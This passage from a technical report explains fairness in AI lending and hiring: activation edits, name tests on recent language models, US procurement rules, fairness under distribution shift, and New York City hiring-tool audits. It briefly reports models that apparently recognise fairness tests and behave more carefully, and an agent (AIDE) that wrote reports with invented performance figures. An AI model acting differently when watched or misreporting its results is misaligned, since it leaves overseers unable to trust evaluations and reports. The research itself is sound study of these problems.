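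Karvonen and Marks instead edited the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it reads. They averaged these over synthetic applications from each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction $u$ that tracks race, and another that tracks sex. If $v$ is the model's current activation and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups along $u$, the edit is

$$v' = v-(\langle v,u\rangle-b)\,u$$

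Suppose activations for Black applicants average 2 along the race direction and those for white applicants average 6. The midpoint is 4, so the edit changes an applicant's value of 5.5 to 4 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. It does this for every applicant, at every word and in every layer of the model.

The edit reduced the gaps to under 2.5 points in every setting tested, and usually to under 1. It also worked when only a college affiliation hinted at race, although the directions came from data in which race was explicit or suggested by names. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 0.5 points in two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points in two others. Karvonen and Marks tried the edit only on the four open-weight models, because outsiders can't change the activations of models they rent from a vendor.

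Applying the rule inside the model has the strongest results of the four options, though they come from a single study. The edit hides an attribute from the model, so it addresses unequal treatment but would not fix the degree requirement in the earlier example. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) compared internal edits with prompts and warns that reducing one bias can worsen others.

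Leaving the activations unchanged is also risky. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied mortgage decisions by open-weight models that treated Black and white applicants' names alike. The models still contained information about race, and amplifying it could reverse decisions. A small amount of further training could also make a model biased, so a lender should repeat its tests after any fine-tuning.

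### Name tests on newer models

Racial gaps in models' hiring decisions may have shrunk or reversed since the first widely used chatbots. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of applicants who were identical except for a typically Black or white name. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back white applicants 2.1 percentage points more often. Each of the 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured Black applicants, by up to 3 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or sex. The prompts did not tell the models to avoid bias. Because only one model dates from 2023, the study is better evidence about recent models than about a general reversal.

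A 3-point gap in interview rates matters more when the employer is more selective. Interview rates of 50% and 47% give an impact ratio of 0.94, but rates of 10% and 7% give 0.70.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five more capable models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3, Qwen3.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated, approved or ranked applications for jobs, loans and emergency care. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Black applicants' job ratings were 0.05 points higher on a five-point scale, but this difference was not significant after that correction.

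One possible explanation is that the models recognised the test. *FairFund-Bench* (2026) argues that models may answer more carefully when given obvious pairs of identical applications than when given prompts resembling real use. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models what such a request was for, 89% of the answers identified a test of fairness or bias. They therefore also mixed the names among applications of varying quality, and only 2% of answers then identified such a test. They still found no racial gap in job rankings, and could rule out even a small penalty for Black applicants. Their results for loan and emergency-care rankings were less precise.

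These results are encouraging, but the prompts were minimal. None of these 2026 tests combined an anti-bias instruction with the kind of company descriptions that led to biased results in Karvonen and Marks's tests, so they don't show whether the newest models would handle such prompts better.

A fairness result for one question may not hold for another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the male version of a résumé a higher salary, by 1% to 2.8% on average. Much of the difference came from wording the researchers had added, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical wording, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of the four models tested in the role of an ordinary recruiter. So a lender that uses a model to choose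 interviewees and to propose pay needs to test each use. If the model can also request more information, the lender should compare how often it does so for each group, as *AgentFairBench* (2026) does for agents that take several steps before deciding.

### Federal contracts and state discrimination law

A vendor that adds fairness rules to a language model may also have to meet US federal purchasing rules. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that requires the models federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

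*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how agencies should apply the order. New contracts for language models must include the two principles, and a vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose its contract. Agencies may ask for the vendor's bias tests, its standing instructions to the model, and any changes it made to comply with the rules of another government, including a US state. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

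The guidance doesn't define an ideological dogma. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many agencies, proposed a contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the draft counts diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma that AI systems may not be programmed to favour. GSA published a revised draft in June (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

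The order applies to what the government buys, so it doesn't release a private employer from state law. California still treats an employer's anti-bias testing, or lack of it, as evidence in a discrimination case, and New Jersey enforces its disparate-impact rule. A vendor that sells to both the government and private employers can probably comply with the order and state law by making its model ignore race and sex, since treating applicants alike is hard to describe as a dogma. This would also restrain the preferences for women and Black applicants that the hiring tests found. A model tuned to produce equal selection rates is riskier, because although it might help a New Jersey employer defend itself, a federal buyer could see it as a built-in ideological judgement.

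The order makes an exception for judgements that users request or can see. This exception more easily covers rules that customers write in their prompts, but prompts are the least reliable place for rules. A vendor that edits the model's activations could try to use the same exception by documenting the edit for its customers.

### Agents that write the pipeline

Language models can also build a conventional pipeline from a written request. Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter (2026), in *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?*, gave this job to two agents, programs that use a language model to write, run and revise code. AIDE used GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini, and MLZero used GPT-4.1. Each had to build a classifier for malignant skin lesions from more than 17,000 images labelled by skin tone. The researchers wrote four versions of the request and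 ran each agent seven times on each version:

| Request | What AIDE's code did | What MLZero's code did |
|---|---|---|
| Classify the lesions | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input in about half the runs |
| Also "be fair towards skin tone" | Ignored skin tone | Used skin tone as an input and reweighed the diagnoses, not the skin tones |
| Also minimise a stated gap | Measured the gap and tried to narrow it in 3 of 7 runs | Reported results by skin tone in 2 runs |
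| Also consider suggested methods | Measured the gap and tried to narrow it in all 7 runs | Reweighed skin-tone groups in 2 of 7 runs |

The researchers tested the classifiers on 656 other images and measured AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a malignant lesion above a benign one (50% is guessing). Every agent-built classifier scored at least 10 points below a panel of dermatologists. Pipelines written by human experts were more accurate and fairer across skin tones than the agents' pipelines, and their results varied much less from run to run.

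More specific requests changed the code without making the results fairer. For the darkest skin tones, AUC was often close to 50%, and giving those images more weight didn't help the classifiers tell the lesions apart. AIDE also had a bug that kept some pipelines from running, but until the researchers fixed the bug, AIDE still produced reports with invented performance figures.

GPT-4.1 is much older than the GPT-5.6 model in Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, and Richter and colleagues plan to evaluate other models. A stronger model would probably make fewer coding errors and might build a much better classifier, but it would still have to guess what "be fair" means if the request didn't include a definition.

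*FairAgent* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model more narrowly. The language model examines a dataset, suggests which attributes to protect and which fairness method to use, and prepares the data. The user can overrule its suggestions. The system then trains a model with an established method and adjusts the settings until the fairness gap is close to the user's chosen value.

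Dai and colleagues ran the system with Gemini 2.0, o1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek-V2 on census and law-school data, aiming for a gap of 0.05 with a tolerance of 0.01. All 40 reported gaps were below 0.06, though 23 were above 0.05. Accuracy was 82% to 85% on the census data and about 90% on the law-school data, apart from one result of 73%. The tables don't include results for the untreated models, so they show that the system can meet a target gap but not how much disparity it removed.

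FairAgent also had an easier task. Its datasets are small tables that researchers have used for years, while Richter and colleagues disguised their image data so that the agents couldn't rely on memorised solutions. But FairAgent's design has a clear advantage for a lender, because its fairness target is a number checked by ordinary code rather than a phrase interpreted by the language model. A lender that uses a freer agent can get some of the same protection by putting the finished pipeline through the same release gate as its engineers' work and calculating the results itself instead of accepting the agent's report.

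## Whether fairness holds when the population changes

A pipeline that passes its release gate has met its fairness target on past applicants. Next year's applicants may differ because the economy has changed, the lender has opened in a new region, or a competitor has taken its best customers. A difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. The model's own decisions can also cause a shift, because getting a loan changes people's finances before they apply again.

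### Three kinds of change

In a **covariate shift**, the mix of applicants changes, but applicants with the same details repay as often as before. Suppose 750 of group B's 1,000 applicants have high debt, up from 650. If the lender still approves 70% of people with low debt and 20% of people with high debt, it now approves 325 people in group B, and the impact ratio falls from 0.667 to 0.578. Error rates usually change too. If the model refuses good borrowers more often when they have high debt, group B's true positive rate falls as its debt rises. But a score that gave each type of applicant the right chance of repaying remains correct after the shift.

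In a **label shift**, the share of people who would repay changes, but repayers and defaulters each look the same on paper as before. In a **changed relationship** (also called concept shift), applicants look the same but repay more or less often than people with their details used to.

A lender could easily confuse the last two. Suppose group B's repayment rate falls from 40% to 30%, and nothing changes in group A:

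| Group B | Before | Label shift | Changed relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 37.5% | 31.25% | 37.5% |
| Impact ratio | 0.667 | 0.556 | 0.667 |
| True positive rate | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| False positive rate | 12.5% | 12.5% | 21.4% |
| Precision | 80% | 72% | 60% |

Under the label shift, fewer applicants look like good borrowers, so the lender approves fewer. Equalized odds holds exactly as well as before, but the impact ratio and precision get worse. In the last column, a big local employer has closed, and a quarter of the people who would have repaid now default, whatever their score. The lender approves as many people as before, so its impact ratio doesn't change. The gap in false positive rates between the groups shrinks from 15.6 points to 6.7 because the lender now gives more loans to people in group B who can't repay.

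Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove the label-shift result in general in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. Any measure that depends only on error rates within groups stays the same, while selection rates and precision can change. They also prove that if a useful model has equal selection rates, a label shift will make them unequal unless the changes in the two groups offset each other. Suppose the lender lowers group B's cut-off until it approves 56.25% of both groups, which gives B a true positive rate of 86.25% and a false positive rate of 36.25%. If B's base rate then falls by 10 points, its selection rate falls by 5 points. The two groups' selection rates stay equal only if A's base rate falls by 10.7 points at the same time.

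Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, set out conditions under which fairness gaps stay the same, whatever the type of shift. The gap in selection rates stays the same if each group's inputs have the same distribution as before. The equalized-odds gap stays the same if, within each group, the inputs of repayers and the inputs of defaulters each have the same distribution as before. A change in the groups' sizes alone, such as group B growing from a third of applicants to half, affects neither gap, because both compare rates calculated within each group.

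### A limit on the drift

If a group's error rates stay fixed, its selection rate depends only on its base rate $\pi$:

$$\text{selection rate}=\pi\,TPR+(1-\pi)\,FPR$$

When the base rate changes by $\Delta\pi$, the selection rate therefore changes by $(TPR-FPR)\,\Delta\pi$. This formula, which Asiaee and Aryan use to describe the drift, also limits how far the gap between two groups can widen:

$$\text{change in gap}\ \le\ |TPR_A-FPR_A|\,|\Delta\pi_A|+|TPR_B-FPR_B|\,|\Delta\pi_B|$$

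Suppose the lender is confident that neither group's base rate will move by more than 5 points next year. Its gap can then grow by at most 0.469 × 5 + 0.625 × 5, or about 5.5 points. In the worst case, the gap would rise from 18.75 to 24.2 points and the impact ratio would fall to 0.59. To be sure of staying under 20 points all year, the lender would have to start with a gap of no more than about 14.5. A model that separates repayers from defaulters well approves the two at very different rates, so its selection rates drift more than a poor model's when base rates change.

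The same formula lets the lender estimate a new base rate before any of the new loans end. If it approves 31.25% of group B and its error rates haven't changed, the base rate must be (31.25 − 12.5) / 62.5, or 30%. Asiaee and Aryan propose a correction method that relies on the same assumption. It estimates each group's new base rate from applicants whose outcomes are still unknown, adjusts the scores, and sets new cut-offs for each group to restore demographic parity. They tested it on synthetic and partly synthetic data.

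The assumption is strong. If the local employer had closed, the lender would still approve 37.5% of group B, so the calculation would return the old base rate of 40% and miss the entire fall. The method also needs separate cut-offs for each group, which carry legal risks.

### Models moved between places and years

The best evidence on real populations comes from census and hospital records. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) built prediction tasks from US census surveys covering every state from 2014 to 2018. It trained models in one state to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested them in the other 49. Accuracy and the racial gap in favourable predictions could each rise or fall in the new state. A model with cut-offs set to equalise selection rates in its home state often did not equalise them elsewhere.

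Applying a model to a later year mattered much less than applying it to a different place. When Ding and colleagues trained models on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year to 2018, accuracy declined slightly but the racial gap hardly changed. This was true of an ordinary model and of models with a fairness correction to the data, the training or the cut-offs. However, the economy grew steadily in those years, so the result is little evidence of what would happen in a recession that hits one group harder than another.

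One national model with adjusted cut-offs had an accuracy of 79.2% and a racial gap of 0.3 points. Using separate models and cut-offs for each state raised accuracy to 80.2% and left a gap of 0.6 points in the other direction. Without any adjustment, the state models were already 1.1 points more accurate than the national one, so most of the gain came from training locally.

The study also casts doubt on how far earlier results apply today. Many tests of fairness methods on census data use the Adult dataset, which comes from a 1994 survey, and predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. That year, 76% of all people and 88% of Black people earned less than that. Because so many Black people in the data have the same label, their outcomes are unusually easy to predict, and a standard model is right about 91.4% of them, compared with 85% of people overall. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt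 the data and moved the threshold to about $25,000, reaching demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more than it did near $50,000. A method that loses little accuracy on Adult may therefore lose more on a lender's own applicants.

Schrouff and colleagues studied two medical models, one of which identified skin conditions from photographs and was trained on 12,024 cases from two US states. On new US cases, its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points.

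To find out why, they drew a diagram of which variables influence which, then tested whether each variable differed between the countries by more than its causes could explain. To compare diagnoses, for example, they first weighted the patients so that age and sex matched. Everything they tested had changed. The Colombian patients were older, some conditions were more or less common at a given age and sex, and the images themselves differed. When all of these change, none of the conditions for keeping a fairness measure is met.

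The other model predicted which intensive-care patients would stay longer than three days. It was trained on data from general units and then applied to cardiac units in the same hospital, where the accuracy gap between men and women grew from 1 point to 2.7. The largest gap between age groups was about 7 points in both places, but patients aged 45 to 64 got less accurate predictions than others in the general units and more accurate ones in the cardiac units.

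The researchers then tried to repair the age gap by adjusting the model's outputs for equalized odds, using only data from the general units. In those units, the adjustment removed almost all of the violation and cut the accuracy gap to 0.8 points. In the cardiac units, it raised the violation from 0.05 to 0.16 and widened the accuracy gap to 11.4 points. A correction fitted to one population can therefore do harm in another, even within the same hospital. Equalized odds would have held under a pure label shift, but patients with the same outcome had different illnesses and treatments in the two types of unit.

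All these studies kept the model fixed. Lenders also retrain their models, which can change the model and the population at the same time. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites work by Ajarra and Basu (2026) on which updates preserve equal selection rates. It also simulates drift, but the simulation was designed to reverse 60% of each correction, so it can't show how often retraining reverses corrections.

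### Training for a range of populations

Instead of meeting a constraint on one dataset, a lender can require its model to meet it on every population in some set $\mathcal{Q}$ that it considers possible:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{average loss}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}}\,\big|r_A(\theta;Q)-r_B(\theta;Q)\big|\le\varepsilon$$

The guarantee holds only for populations in the set. If the set contains only populations in which base rates move by up to 5 points, the guarantee doesn't cover a fall of 10 points or a changed relationship. A larger set covers more changes, but the lender must give up accuracy to guard against populations that may never appear.

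*From Fragile to Certified* (2025) defines the set by distance, as every population that can be reached by changing the existing records by a limited total amount. The method reports the worst fairness gap among these populations, and that gap can also be used as a penalty during training. Someone must decide how to measure the distance, including how many dollars of income count as much as one missed payment.

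In one experiment, the researchers drew 1,000 records from home-equity credit data, trained a model, and compared its measured gap with the gap on the full dataset, repeating this 10,000 times. The measured gap varied a lot between samples, and the worst-case figure was usually above the true one, as intended. Because the samples all came from the same population, the experiment supports the method as protection against small samples, but doesn't test whether the set would contain a real population change such as the move to Colombia.

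*A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trains a model to stay fair when the groups' shares of the population change. The model doesn't receive the protected attribute when it makes predictions. On two older datasets, the researchers simulated the change by reweighting records. On census data, they ran a more realistic test: they chose the settings using three states and measured the results on others. A lender planning to expand could run a similar test by holding out whole regions instead of random applicants.

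Another approach is to use only inputs whose role stays the same across places. Schrouff and colleagues explain that this approach fails if the outcome itself shifts, and that it may leave no usable inputs when many things change together, as in their intensive-care data. Other methods adapt a model to each new place, but many need some outcome data from that place, and the organisation ends up with a separate model for every site. Schrouff and colleagues therefore recommend collecting data early from the places where a model will be used. A lender, for example, could make a few hundred loans in a new region under its old process and wait for the results.

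### When the decisions change the borrowers

A loan changes the person who gets it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled this with credit scores. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points, one who defaults loses 150, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. If $\rho(x)$ is the chance that someone with score $x$ repays, the expected change from giving that person a loan is

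$$\Delta(x)=75\,\rho(x)-150\,\big(1-\rho(x)\big)$$

This is positive only if the chance of repaying is above two-thirds. To find the effect on a group, the lender adds up the changes for everyone it approves and divides by the number of applicants in the group. For group B, three rules give these results:

| Rule for group B | Approved and repay | Approved and default | Average score change |
|---|---|---|---|
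| Original rule | 300 | 75 | +11.3 |
| Randomised rule for equalized odds | 300 | 169 | −2.8 |
| Lower cut-off for equal selection rates | 345 | 218 | −6.8 |

Both fairness rules approve more people in group B, and both leave its average score lower than if the lender had refused everyone. Under the original rule, both groups' average scores rise, but group A gains 16.9 points and the gap between them grows by 5.6 points. Under the randomised rule, the gap grows by 19.7 points.

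More lending to group B doesn't always have this result. If a default loses as much as 3.5 good loans earn, the lender loses money on anyone with less than a 78% chance of repaying, but borrowers gain on average as long as their chance is above 67%. Approving people between those two figures would lose the lender some money but help the group. Liu and colleagues prove that both demographic parity and equal opportunity can raise, maintain or lower a group's average score, depending on how far they push lending beyond this range. Equal opportunity can also lead a lender to approve fewer people in the disadvantaged group than it would if it were maximising profit.

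They then simulated the rules for Black and white consumers, using the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had analysed. When a default cost the bank four times what a good loan earned, demographic parity lowered Black consumers' average score, while equal opportunity and profit maximisation did not. When a default cost ten times as much, none of the rules lowered it, because the bank lent so cautiously that even equal selection rates did not lead to harmful lending.

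The case for a constraint is stronger if the lender underestimates how many people in group B would repay. It then refuses people whom a loan would help, and a rule that raises approvals partly corrects the mistake. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach, in which the lender sets a maximum loss of profit and, within that limit, chooses the cut-off that most raises the disadvantaged group's average score. This requires a good estimate of how loans affect people, which is the weakest part of the model. The 75 and 150 points are assumptions, and the simulation covers only one round of lending.

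Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use a similar model to ask when a fairer rule eventually benefits the lender too. Suppose a good loan earns 1 and a default costs 5. The lender then breaks even, on average, on a first loan to an applicant with a five-in-six chance of repaying. If she repays, her score rises and her chance of repaying a second loan might be 90%, which would make that loan worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 to the lender. If she defaults, her score falls and the lender refuses her next time, at no further cost. The first loan therefore creates an expected future gain of 5/6 × 0.4 ≈ 0.33, which the lender forgoes by refusing her.

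A simulation of 500,000 applicants used the same costs and a fairness rule meant to lower the refusal rate of the worse-off group. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much fairness counted against the lender's losses. When repayment added 75 points and default subtracted 150, every weight below about 0.19 was a poor choice because some higher weight left neither side worse off in the next round and at least one side better off. At a weight of about 0.19, the cut-off for Black applicants had dropped from about 655 to 580, and the cut-off for white applicants hadn't moved.

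The result depends on how the rule achieves fairness. When the simulated lender instead aimed for equal refusal rates, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants, and its later losses were lowest when it gave fairness no weight. The comparison also favours generous lending, because it counts only losses after scores have changed and leaves out what the lender loses on the extra loans in the first round.

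Valdrighi and colleagues showed that a lender that judges its model by accuracy can miss harm to borrowers. In one simulation, scores could only fall, and only after a default. As the lender approved more Black applicants, more of them defaulted and their scores dropped. The model's accuracy then improved because fewer of the people the lender refused would have repaid.

### Outcomes the lender never sees

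All these calculations require knowing who would have repaid, but the lender never learns this about the people it refuses. Himabindu Lakkaraju and co-workers called this the selective labels problem in 2017. In the lender's records, 80% of borrowers in each group repay, which hides the difference in base rates.

The missing outcomes make some mistakes much more persistent than others. If the model overestimates how likely seasonal workers are to repay, the lender approves them, some default, and the next version of the model learns from the defaults. If the model underestimates their likelihood of repaying, the lender refuses them all and gets no evidence of the mistake, so retraining on the new records repeats it despite the additional data.

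Approving a random sample of refused applicants would break this cycle. If the lender approved 5% of the 625 people it refuses in group B, it would make about 31 loans, of which 5 would be repaid and 26 would not. If each default cancels the earnings from 3.5 good loans, the lender would lose about as much as 86 good loans earn. The 26 borrowers who defaulted would also damage their credit. With only 31 outcomes, the lender could estimate the repayment rate among refused applicants only as somewhere between about 3% and 29%. It would lose less money by sampling mostly people just below the cut-off, fewer of whom would default, and giving the few it samples from further down more weight in training. Such experiments are harder to defend where more is at stake, as in Valdrighi and colleagues' example of deciding bail by tossing a coin.

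Policing data can create a stronger loop, because where police patrol determines which crimes are recorded. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past records show 60 crimes in one and 50 in the other. Each day the police patrol the district with more recorded crime and record one crime there. After 100 days the records show 160 crimes and 50, and a model trained on them would estimate that the first district has more than three times as much crime. Danielle Ensign and co-workers analysed runaway loops of this kind mathematically, using models in which drawing a coloured ball from an urn changes the odds of later draws.

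A partial remedy is to correct each record for the chance that the police were there to make it. Suppose they patrol the first district on 75 of 100 days and the second on 25, and record 75 crimes in the first and 25 in the second. Dividing each count by the share of days patrolled gives 100 for both districts, which shows that crime is equal. This works only if every district gets some patrols. A lender needs to record how likely each person was to be approved in a random sample so that it can make the same correction.

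### Fair in each round and unfair overall

Meeting a fairness constraint in every period doesn't guarantee fairness over all the periods combined. Suppose the lender satisfies equal opportunity each year, approving 80% of good borrowers in both groups in a boom year and 50% in both groups in a recession year. If 900 of group A's 1,000 good borrowers apply during the boom and 900 of group B's 1,000 apply during the recession, the lender approves 77% of A's good borrowers over the two years and 53% of B's, a gap that the annual reports would not show.

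According to Valdrighi and colleagues, research on long-term fairness has repeatedly found that enforcing a fairness measure in each round can fail over the full period or even harm the disadvantaged group. They cite 2020 simulation studies by Alexander D'Amour and co-workers, and work by Liu and colleagues. They also cite a 2024 result by Seamus Somerstep and co-workers that the effects of decisions can make conflicting fairness measures compatible.

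Newer methods are designed to choose decisions for their long-run results. Many use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the consequences of a sequence of decisions. These methods require either knowledge of how decisions affect people or permission to experiment. A 2026 method by Kun Jin and co-workers changes the loss so that repeated retraining reduces unfairness instead of reinforcing it. As with the simpler models, a lender needs a figure for how a loan affects a borrower, and a wrong figure can reverse the recommendation. If a default lowered the borrower's score by 100 points instead of 150, the randomised rule would raise group B's average score by 5.6 points instead of lowering it by 2.8.

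The lender could measure that effect in its own records. Applicants just above and just below its cut-off are nearly alike, but only those above it got a loan, so comparing the two groups' credit scores a year or two later gives a rough estimate of the loan's effect. If 70% of those just above the cut-off repaid and the figures of 75 and −150 were right, their scores should end up about 7.5 points higher on average than those of applicants just below it. The comparison becomes less reliable if loan officers often override the cut-off or if refused applicants borrow elsewhere. It also doesn't measure the effect on people far below the cut-off, but it does cover the borderline applicants, whom a looser lending rule would approve first.

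## Audits before release and monitoring in use

An organisation can compare how a model treats different groups once, before release, or repeatedly while the model is in use. An audit is usually a check by an outsider at one point in time. Its result depends on what the auditor calculates, whose records the auditor uses and how old those records are. Monitoring repeats a few of the same calculations every month or quarter, so it can catch changes that happen between audits.

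New York City has the best-documented audit requirement. Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it in July 2023.

### What a New York audit calculates

If a tool decides who moves forward, the auditor calculates the ordinary impact ratio. If it gives scores, DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) replaces the selection rate with a "scoring rate", the share of a category whose scores are above the median for everyone:

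$$\text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{category's scoring rate}}{\text{scoring rate of the highest-scoring category}}$$

The auditor calculates impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. The audit does not cover age or disability. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.40 has complied with it, though the number could help an applicant who sues under another law.

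The median is a poor substitute for the cut-off that a selective employer uses. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply, and 500 in each group score above the median. The published ratio of the groups' rates is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, and 160 of them are from group A and 40 from group B, group B's interview rate is only 0.25 times group A's.

Auditors must normally use records of real applicants, which may come from several employers. An employer can rely on other employers' records only if it contributed its own or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data but must explain where it came from.

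The auditor leaves out people whose sex or race is unknown but must report how many there are. In the rule's example, 170 of 390 Black applicants were selected, for an impact ratio of 0.84, and another 250 people had an unknown sex or race. If all 250 were Black applicants, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.00 if it had selected them all, because Black applicants would then have the highest selection rate. Neither extreme is likely, but readers can't tell from the published ratio how wide the range is.

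An auditor may also omit the impact ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. A percentage is the wrong test of reliability, because 1.9% of 100,000 applicants is 1,900 people, enough for a reliable ratio. In another example in *The Rules of the City of New York*, an employer scores 168 people for "culture fit". Only four are Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men, but they make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor can't omit their ratio under this rule. Three of the four score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate, at 75%. If the fourth had also scored above the median, the highest rate would have been 100%, and the ratio for Hispanic men would have dropped from 1.00 to 0.75.

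### Few employers published audits

For Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, only 267 of the employers had open jobs covered by the law at the time, and among those the students found 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

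These counts don't show that the other employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that outsiders who find no audit can't tell whether the employer is violating the law, has no such tool, or has decided that its tool doesn't count.

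Employers also have a financial reason not to publish, because a discrimination case based on a published ratio could cost them much more than the fines. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation costs at most $547,500 a year.

The city did little to find violators. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review that called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of test calls to the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

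DCWP agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still warned employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the department has since become generally more aggressive, with more money and staff under a new commissioner. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

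Connecticut modeled its law on New York's but left out the audit requirement. Connecticut's law takes effect in October 2027 and will require employers to tell people about the tool and its data. If someone sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every published audit they could find up to November 2024. They spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations, including about 2% of the Fortune 500. The city keeps no central list, and some employers had replaced the previous year's report with a new one at the same web address.

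In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with Wright and colleagues' study, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8, because a single audit reports many ratios. If each audit reported 18 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of being below 0.8, about half of the audits would include at least one below 0.8.

The quality of the audits varied widely. Three-quarters of the reports used real applicants' records and 16% used test data (the rest were unclear). One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results couldn't be used to assess the tool. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor compares every group with the one that has the highest rate. Some employers had posted identical results, apparently because their auditor had pooled the data.

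In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could go, using the same kind of worst case as the 0.51 above. Where the number of applicants with missing data was known, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues consider this worst case unrealistic. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of races and sexes as everyone else, the share fell to 28%, which is still high enough to make many of the reassuring ratios doubtful.

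### Disparities hidden by pooling

Pooling records from different jobs can hide a disparity even when every applicant's race is recorded. The best evidence comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them. Applicants played short online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, and a model for each position compared their play with that of at least 50 current employees. The models recommended 58% of applicants on average, and employers usually rejected the rest without a person looking at the application.

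The researchers first pooled all the applications, as pymetrics had done in an earlier analysis. They then tested each position separately and counted it as having adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant.

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Pooled impact ratio | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
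| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| The same, corrected for repeated testing | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

All four pooled ratios are well above 0.8. But after the correction, 25.9% of applications from Black applicants and 14.7% of those from Asian applicants went to positions with adverse impact against their group. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the rate of the most-selected group, about 41,000 more of their applications would have moved forward.

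Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains the difference with a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. These invented numbers show how the two cancel out:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 0.60 |
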